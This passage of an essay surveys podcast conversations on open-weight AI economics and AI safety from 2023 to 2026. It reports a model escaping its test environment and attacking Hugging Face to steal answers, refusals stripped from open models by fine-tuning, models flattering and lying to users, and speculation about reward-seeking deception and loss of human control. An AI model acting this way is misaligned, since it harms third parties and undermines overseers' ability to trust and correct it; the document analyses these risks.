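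When Labenz asked whether the company with the best model could keep high profit margins, Mostaque said it couldn't without distribution and data. One reason, which Labenz credited to him in August, was that Google and OpenAI were "uneconomic actors" willing to sell at or below cost. This was a better answer to Labenz's list of moats than the Google memo had been, because OpenAI could stay ahead of every open model and still earn little if Google was prepared to lose money.

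Lessin predicted Meta's behavior better than Mostaque did. Mostaque said that Meta had moved to non-commercial releases and that regulation would make openness harder. Lessin expected fewer companies overall to support open models, but he thought Meta would continue because it made its money from advertising and wanted to attract engineers. A month later, Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2.

### Owning a model instead of renting one

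Three days after the Mostaque debate, the show released Labenz's interview *Your Model, Your Weights with MosaicML's Abhi Venigalla and Jonathan Frankle*. MosaicML helped customers train their own models and keep the weights. A company that rented GPT-4 sent its text to OpenAI's computers, paid by the token and had to accept any changes OpenAI made. It could fine-tune some OpenAI models but couldn't download the result, which Labenz described as building a model in order to rent it. A company that trained its own model and kept the weights could keep its data private and run the model on any suitable computer, but it had to pay for the training and take responsibility for the model's behaviour.

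MosaicML's showpiece was MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, an interview with the same two guests, presented it as the best open-source model licensed for commercial use. Willison (2023), in *5th May 2023*, noted that MosaicML had released it mainly to show how cheap and powerful its training service was. The costs people quoted that spring were for very different kinds of work.

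| What the money bought | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA | $300 | Patel and Ahmad |
| MPT-7B, trained from scratch in 9.5 days | $200,000 | Willison |
| A model of GPT-3's quality, trained from scratch with MosaicML | Under $500,000 | The Cognitive Revolution |
| GPT-4 | $100 million (rumoured) | The Cognitive Revolution |

Sernau's case was strongest for fine-tuning, but Vicuna cost $300 to train only because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. An independent company could afford to train something like GPT-3, which was three years old. GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about 200 times as much to train.

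Frankle and Venigalla also discussed how MosaicML divided up the cent a customer paid for 20,000 tokens. That is 50 cents per million tokens, a quarter of the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though a model like MPT-7B is weaker. Labenz's point about Athena applies here, since the saving matters only to a company that processes an enormous amount of text. MosaicML still had plenty of customers, and the two guests told Labenz that anyone interested should call soon, because they had to choose between using their computers for research and for clients. Two weeks after the episode, Kempner Institute's *MosaicML Acquisition* (2023) reported that the data company Databricks would buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion.

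### Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Hugging Face

On 2 August, Labenz judged Llama 2 to be roughly as good as GPT-3.5, which no other open model had approached. Mowshowitz mostly agreed but said the model was bad at writing code. He repeated a joke that "best open source model sounds a lot better than fifth best model". He saw nothing original in Meta's paper and thought any company willing to spend the money could have done the same. Labenz replied that Llama 2 was still improving when training stopped, so Meta might have something better. By Labenz's rough comparison, Meta had caught up with the model behind ChatGPT about eight months after ChatGPT's launch, less than half the delay he had estimated in June.

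Neither was sure why Meta had given away a model that Labenz guessed had cost tens of millions of dollars. Mowshowitz suggested that it wanted to weaken companies that sold models, get free work from outside developers and recruit people who believed in open-source software. Labenz doubted the first two motives. OpenAI had more demand than its computers could serve, so he didn't expect Llama 2 to reduce its sales, and any company could copy what outside developers discovered. Mowshowitz thought the copying would take a month at most. This undercuts Sernau's claim that Meta was the "one clear winner" from the leak. Labenz concluded that the release was mainly a matter of principle.

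OpenAI began offering fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo later in August. In the 25 August episode, *OpenAI's GPT3.5 Turbo and the State of AI*, Labenz called it the big release of the week and dismissed talk of "no moats" as "distracting noise". In June he had named fine-tuning for a narrow task as a good reason to leave GPT-4. Customers could now fine-tune a model about as good as Llama 2 through OpenAI, though they still couldn't download its weights.

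Six days later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *How Hugging Face raised $235M*, he and Torenberg discussed Hugging Face, whose website lets people share open models. The company had just raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to the episode's listing. They compared it with Yelp and Product Hunt, which also depend on their users' contributions, and asked what it would look like as a $50 billion company. In September 2026, according to Sacra, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $13 billion. Two months earlier, Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future*, had put its annual recurring revenue at just over $100 million. The price was up to 130 times that revenue, which makes more sense for a company that sells chips to people running open models than for an investor who wants income from the website.

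By December 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the best public models from American labs. The gap was smaller than Labenz's figure of 18 months to two years, but it had not closed, as Sernau had predicted it would. Labenz had expected it to shrink and grow as each side released new models, and had warned that unreleased models would hide its true size. The leading labs now have stronger models that they have not released. He was wrong about China. In June 2023 he thought it was not racing to build chatbots, because its draft rules on training data looked impossible to meet.

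His comparison with cloud computing has lasted better. Sequoia Capital told founders in *Own Your Intelligence* that more of its companies wanted models they owned "down to the weights", but it still recommended closed models for coding and the most demanding work.

### The danger of releasing weights

A company that sells access to a model can correct it, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Tallinn's warning that a thief could copy a stolen model without limit applies equally to a model the developer gives away.

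Meta had red-teamed Llama 2 and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Mowshowitz had heard that a version without the refusals was online within days. He hadn't looked for it, but he said it would be easy to make, because a developer can penalise the model each time it refuses until it stops. The cheap fine-tuning that Sernau admired can also be used to remove refusals.

Mowshowitz said that openly releasing frontier models, the most capable of their time, was "the worst thing you can do in the world". He didn't think Llama 2 was good enough to be an immediate disaster, and was glad that Meta wasn't better at building models. But he feared the precedent, because each release would attract developers who expected the next one, and Meta would find it harder to stop when a model became dangerous. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had acknowledged that future models might need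 more care but saw no need for it yet.

Labenz's red-team work gives Zuckerberg some support, because models older than GPT-4 had answered Labenz's question about mass killing too vaguely to help anyone. Removing the refusals from a model at that level makes it answer such questions but doesn't make it much more capable. Open models have since improved a great deal, so this defence of Llama 2 does not cover its successors.

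In June Labenz had supported Altman's proposal to regulate only the largest training runs and leave open-source developers and start-ups alone. This would allow releases like MPT-7B while restricting the most capable models. But a fixed limit on computing power would protect less each year, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, as it had for GPT-3. Sernau thought such control was already "a fiction", since anyone with bad intentions could use a free model. This argument applies only to harms that free models are capable enough to cause.

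Supporters of open weights also worried about a few companies controlling AI. Introducing the June debate, Labenz said that Mostaque's plan for many small, local models would appeal to billions of people who didn't want to depend on American or Chinese corporations. He expected it to be both democratising and destabilising. MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, a profile of MosaicML, opens with the argument that AI's impact can't be fair if one company builds and controls the models. Open weights let more people use and adapt a model, but they do much less to spread the power to make one. In 2023, many open-source developers depended on what Meta chose to release.

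A stronger argument for open release is that it lets outsiders study the models. OpenAI used to show customers the most likely next tokens at each step of GPT-3's output, with their probabilities, which Labenz had found useful for studying the model. It stopped doing this with GPT-4. Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate those probabilities themselves and also examine what happens inside the model. IBM has since described a tool, vLLM-Hook, that lets users inspect and steer a model's internal operations as it runs. But when researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open model, its developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

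The podcast gave these arguments far less time than the commercial ones. About 12 of the roughly 80 minutes in the June episode on moats were on safety, and Labenz and Torenberg used them to discuss whether the labs were racing and whether Altman sincerely wanted regulation. In the MosaicML interview, the chapter on red-teaming lasted about a minute. Mowshowitz made the fullest case against releasing weights, but only in part of a 14-minute discussion of Llama 2, much of which was about Meta's motives and the model's quality. The chapter titles of both late-August episodes are almost entirely about business and technology.

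Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Other companies are now arguing for openness. More than 20 technology firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft, have signed an open letter asking American lawmakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. According to IBM's summary, the signatories argued that these models give customers more control and let organisations evaluate a model and adapt it to their needs.

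## The conversations on AI safety

Zvi Mowshowitz, who made the show's fullest case against releasing model weights, first appeared on 11 July 2023. He had played games competitively and worked as a trader before he began writing about COVID in 2020. By 2023 he was writing more than 10,000 words a week about AI on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Like Labenz, he had discovered the subject through Yudkowsky's writing and left the research to stronger mathematicians. In *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he explained why he thought AI might kill everyone and who could prevent it.

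### From useful tools to dangerous ones

Mowshowitz thought the language models of 2023 were almost entirely beneficial, and that people exaggerated the harm from misuse. He worried about later systems that would be better than people at finding ways to reach a goal. Such a system could be copied, work faster than a person and draw on far more data, so he saw no reason its abilities would stop at the human level.

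People would then give these systems goals with the word "most" in them, such as making the most money or getting the most dates. A system with a goal like that has never done enough, and extra money and control nearly always help it do better, so it seeks both. Mowshowitz thought this could happen even if nobody set such a goal. People might run more copies of the systems that are best at gathering resources or at persuading people to copy them, and those systems would spread.

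Developers would therefore have to get an AI system's goals right, possibly on the first try. Methods that work while the system is weak may fail just as it becomes strong enough to be dangerous, when people may no longer be able to correct it.

Mowshowitz thought that even success at this would not be enough. He complained that people treat alignment as binary and assume everything will be fine once a system does what its owner wants. Owners would still compete with each other, he argued, and those who left decisions to faster machines would tend to beat those who didn't. People could lose control this way even if every system followed its orders.

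Mowshowitz put his p(doom), or probability of catastrophe, at 50 per cent when he had to give a number. He guessed that about half of the bad outcomes would come from failing to align AI at all, and half from aligning it in a way that proved insufficient. If every alignment failure ends in disaster, these figures imply that alignment succeeds in 75 futures out of 100 and that 25 of those still end badly, so even a complete technical solution would leave a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

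He didn't think a more precise figure was worth much effort. Below 10 per cent, people might reasonably accept some risk for the benefits, and well above 90 they might try desperate measures. He thought few decisions between those points would depend on the exact figure. The April debate on the pause letter supports his view. Labenz and Crivello both began with an estimate of roughly 10 per cent, but one wanted a pause and the other opposed it. They disagreed about how much a pause would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

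### The camps

Labenz divided the debate into accelerationists, AI ethics, AI safety, "doomers", and companies that supposedly exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Mowshowitz denied that the last group existed. He preferred "the worried" to "doomers", and applied the term to people such as the researcher Paul Christiano, whose estimate of the risk he put at 10 to 20 per cent, as well as to people with estimates above 90 per cent.

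Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Mowshowitz agreed with them about almost every technology except advanced AI and dangerous research on pathogens. In August, on EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), he said the debate was shallow because people assumed that everyone must be either for or against technological progress.

His summary of their case for speed resembled the objections to a pause raised in April. Careless developers could get ahead during a delay, and researchers might learn how to make advanced AI safe only when they were close to building it. He called these arguments reasonable but thought other arguments outweighed them. He also described how alignment might prove easy. A model that has absorbed human language and received feedback on its behaviour might acquire decent habits, then apply them more wisely as it became more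 intelligent. He thought this very unlikely but not impossible.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the accelerationist case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Mowshowitz reduced Andreessen's view to the claim that the good guys always win, but the essay has better arguments. Andreessen wrote that living things have motives because they evolved to survive, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. He also objected that nobody had said what evidence would disprove the warnings of extinction. He wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, and thought the greatest risk was that China would get ahead.

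Mowshowitz can answer the point about motives, since a machine doesn't need desires of its own to pursue a goal somebody has given it. The demand for evidence is harder to meet. Labenz remarked that language models understood human values much better than he would have expected five years earlier. Mowshowitz replied that with ten or a hundred times more computing power, a model might suddenly find a different way to earn its rewards, such as deception. He considered this by far the more likely outcome but cited no experiment. Labenz mentioned grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns the general rule. Grokking is evidence that abilities can arrive suddenly, but not that a model's aims will change with them.

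The weakest step in Mowshowitz's argument is the claim that good behaviour by today's systems is no evidence about stronger ones. If that is true, the theory is very hard to test before it is too late. Labenz hardly pressed him on this, having said earlier that he had never heard a good reason to dismiss the concern.

In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, recorded that August, Mowshowitz explained that the model could have raised its score by stealing the answers. This supports his point about goals, because the model harmed a third party to do well at its task. The incident is weaker evidence for a sudden change after a long period of good behaviour. Mowshowitz said the failure had come earlier, and for stupider reasons, than people expected.

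He was less fair to the AI ethics camp, which focuses on present harms such as bias and misinformation. He welcomed its work but resented being told that worrying about extinction was a distraction. He thought it nearly contradictory to fear misinformation from weak models and dismiss the danger from much stronger ones. But fake pictures can mislead voters even if no model can outwit humanity. He also said that some people in the camp simply opposed new technology, and nobody from the camp was there to answer him.

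Labenz hoped that generous public funding might reconcile the two camps. Mowshowitz wished money were the main thing needed, but he wanted costly restrictions on companies and expected the camps to compete over which ones governments would impose.

### Whom to persuade, and of what

Mowshowitz said that if he could persuade one person, he would choose Sam Altman over President Joe Biden. He then named Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, followed by the heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta. He thought Altman understood the danger but had hired many people who didn't, which limited how far he could steer OpenAI. He also thought that if Yann LeCun changed his mind, it would transform the debate.

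Mowshowitz wasn't sure that convincing Biden would achieve much. His doubt looks too dismissive now, because in 2026 the White House got Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model over a concern Mowshowitz considered stupid. He was also wary of frightening the public, who might demand limits on useful products but not on the dangerous training runs.

Mowshowitz wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model without permission. He thought governments could track advanced chips because they are extremely hard to make and countries friendly to the United States control the supply chain. Labenz asked whether Yudkowsky had hurt the cause by saying that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Mowshowitz answered that every law ultimately depends on force and that a credible threat of force makes using it unnecessary, though this argument is less reassuring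 between nuclear powers than within one country.

In *AI Scouting Report Part 3*, a presentation from the same month, Labenz also favoured caution about larger training runs. But he disliked the American ban on selling advanced chips to China because he thought it made China more likely to blockade or attack Taiwan.

He himself still supported AI servants but not yet AI scientists. He thought the good that GPT-4 could do, especially in medicine, greatly outweighed the harm from fraud. Models were already better than an average person at most tasks and were approaching experts, so they were close to surpassing everyone. New chips would soon allow training runs a hundred or a thousand times larger. He expected to learn within two or three years whether progress would level off before AI matched a scientific genius.

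### Companies, liability and tests

On 2 August Mowshowitz returned to discuss the "live players", the organisations able to change the course of AI. Labenz's list included Replit and two companies that made companion chatbots, Character.AI and Inflection. Mowshowitz narrowed the list to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, probably Meta, and China, and said regulators also had some influence. Labenz thought AI companions might transform a society the way opium could. Mowshowitz replied that somebody else would make them if those two companies didn't. Labenz was considering which products could change how people live, while Mowshowitz was considering who might build a dangerous system.

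They also discussed a remark by Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, that GPT-4 was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. Mowshowitz put it well below human level. Leike seemed to be judging average performance across many questions, while Mowshowitz was judging whether the model could solve a hard, unfamiliar problem. This difference affected how Labenz and Mowshowitz viewed OpenAI's safety plan, which was to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher within four years. OpenAI had promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had acquired so far. Mowshowitz feared that human values would become garbled as people taught one AI and that AI taught the next. Labenz's reaction to the plan was "yikes", though he had no better one.

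In July, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In the August episode, Mowshowitz called these "cheap talk" but useful. He thought executives could cite them to shareholders, and companies that cooperated on safety would no longer have to fear antitrust law. He was too optimistic about antitrust law, since in 2026 he was still asking for a waiver as the first thing the White House should grant.

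He also supported making developers of powerful models buy insurance against the harm they might cause. For extinction, he imagined a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, with each life valued at $10 million. The expected loss is $800 trillion, roughly eight years of the world's economic output. No insurer could cover that, so the requirement would amount to a ban. For smaller harms, he worried that courts would make companies pay for all the damage they did, and sometimes far more, while customers paid only a fraction of what a product was worth to them. For example, he paid $20 a month for GPT-4 and thought he got thousands of dollars of value from it.

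Mowshowitz wanted three to five independent organisations to test new models, each in its own way. He feared that a fixed list of tests would replace judgement, so that a company would release a model that passed all hundred items even if its own engineers thought it dangerous. He also feared that tests after training might come too late if training itself became dangerous. Labenz had recently found that a commercial AI phone service would call him with a ransom demand for his child. The company fixed this after he published a recording, but few people seemed to care. The show's episodes of 20 April and 22 September dealt with jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions.

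Mowshowitz predicted that testers would find a problem in GPT-5 that everyone in 2023 would have called a reason not to release it, and that OpenAI would patch it or explain it away and release the model. He didn't list on the show which problems would count, so the forecast is hard to score. He later described two other OpenAI releases in similar terms, saying that GPT-4o flattered its users absurdly and o3 lied to them, yet people kept using both.

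### Three research proposals

That summer Labenz was reading about 150 grant applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely financed. He concluded that good research plans were scarce. Mowshowitz, who had done the job before, asked whether a plan would still make progress if alignment proved very hard. Guests on the show had proposed three different approaches.

Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller's research lab, wanted to supervise a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Its software split a question into small steps that a person could check. To identify the placebo used in a medical trial, for example, a program might first pick out the relevant passages, then answer from those alone. When an answer was wrong, a developer could find the faulty step and improve it. *Iterated Decomposition*, a 2023 paper by Ought's researchers, reports that this method raised accuracy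 on the placebo task from 25 to 65 per cent. A person can check the steps only if they are simple enough to understand, and the model carrying them out remains opaque.

Connor Leahy went further in the interview the show rebroadcast on 19 May. He wanted developers to stop scaling up opaque models and build "cognitive emulations", systems that reason in ways people can follow and have limits their builders understand. A language model could be one component, but the system as a whole should have no unexplained abilities. A strength of this approach is that it avoids creating the kind of mind nobody knows how to align. But any developer who adopted it could fall behind competitors who kept scaling, so it would need something like the limits on training that Mowshowitz wanted.

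Arthur Conmy, the guest on 27 July, worked on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field look for circuits, the small parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. They had found circuits by hand, which could take months. Conmy and his colleagues automated part of the search in their 2023 paper *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Their method starts with one behaviour and a set of prompts that produce it. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, should complete with a number above 32. The researchers prepared altered prompts in which the first year ended in 01, so that almost any ending would make sense. They then treated the model as a network of components joined by connections.

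The program works backwards from the model's output to its input. At each connection, it replaces the signal from the original prompt with the signal from the altered one and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the program permanently removes the connection. The connections that remain are the proposed circuit.

The program kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 such connections in GPT-2 Small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The circuit included all five types of component they had identified. This was a good check of the method, but it covered one narrow behaviour in a small model. The result also depends on the threshold, and a person still has to work out what the remaining components do.

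Mowshowitz supported interpretability research but set a much higher standard for it. He thought it would start to help with dangerous systems when a model could explain one more intelligent than itself, for example, if GPT-5 could understand GPT-6. In 2023, GPT-4 could not explain GPT-2 well. He also warned that the same discoveries might help developers make models more capable.

By 2026 researchers could do more with a model's internal activity but still could not explain a whole model. One study that Labenz and Mowshowitz discussed found that training small models to deny being conscious also made them less likely to attribute minds to animals. The researchers reversed this by directly changing the models' internal activity. Mowshowitz considered the result preliminary and wanted to see it repeated on larger models.

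### Amazon, Anthropic and the race

By the end of September the show was paying more attention to how fast particular companies were moving and who was funding them. The 26 September episode was about when to accelerate AI, a more flexible question than April's argument for or against a pause. The day before, Amazon had announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which had already received $300 million from Google (Confino, 2023, *What is Anthropic?*).

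In July Mowshowitz had wondered whether adding a somewhat safer company to a race made the race better or worse. He thought Anthropic's pitch to investors lacked the caution its founders claimed. Amazon's money made the question more pressing, since it would help Anthropic compete as well as pay for its safety research. The episode *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz*, released on 29 September, covered the deal for about five minutes, including the unusual terms that had probably affected Anthropic's valuation, and then surveyed AI safety work. The preceding 25 minutes were about the "reversal curse", a model's tendency to learn that A is B without learning that B is A.

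### What Mowshowitz had changed his mind about by 2026

The August 2026 conversation was Mowshowitz's eleventh appearance on the show. Several of his views had changed.

| Subject | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) | About 50% | About 70% |
| Training a model on written principles | Very unlikely to be enough | One of his main sources of hope |
| Legal liability | Helpful, but risky if taken too far | His preferred form of regulation |
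| Outside testers | Companies might ignore them | Companies can't hide bad results for long |
| AI and his own writing | Of little use | Useful for checking finished posts |

Labenz supplied the 70 per cent figure, and Mowshowitz used it as his own. Mowshowitz had become more pessimistic overall but more hopeful about constitutional training, in which a model learns from a written set of principles. Anthropic relied on this method heavily. He thought it failed later and less stupidly than rewarding a model for correct results, but he still expected it to fail often. Anthropic's Claude had misbehaved too, and he didn't expect every company to adopt the method.

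He came to trust testers more after watching what happened when companies released models. If a company's report called a model honest and the model lied, users would notice within days. Users can expose faults they encounter in ordinary use, but not a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, the case that worried him most in 2023.

Mowshowitz had not changed his mind about competition. When Labenz told him that another researcher, David Dalrymple, had cut his p(doom) from about 70 per cent to under 5 because constitutional training seemed to work, Mowshowitz replied that even perfectly aligned systems could leave people unable to compete. He now put more emphasis on the drawbacks of preventing this, and said of the options, "All of them sound terrifying." A single group in charge of AI could limit the competition and reserve some decisions for people, but it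 would have enormous power. Without such a group, competition would push people to hand more and more decisions to machines.
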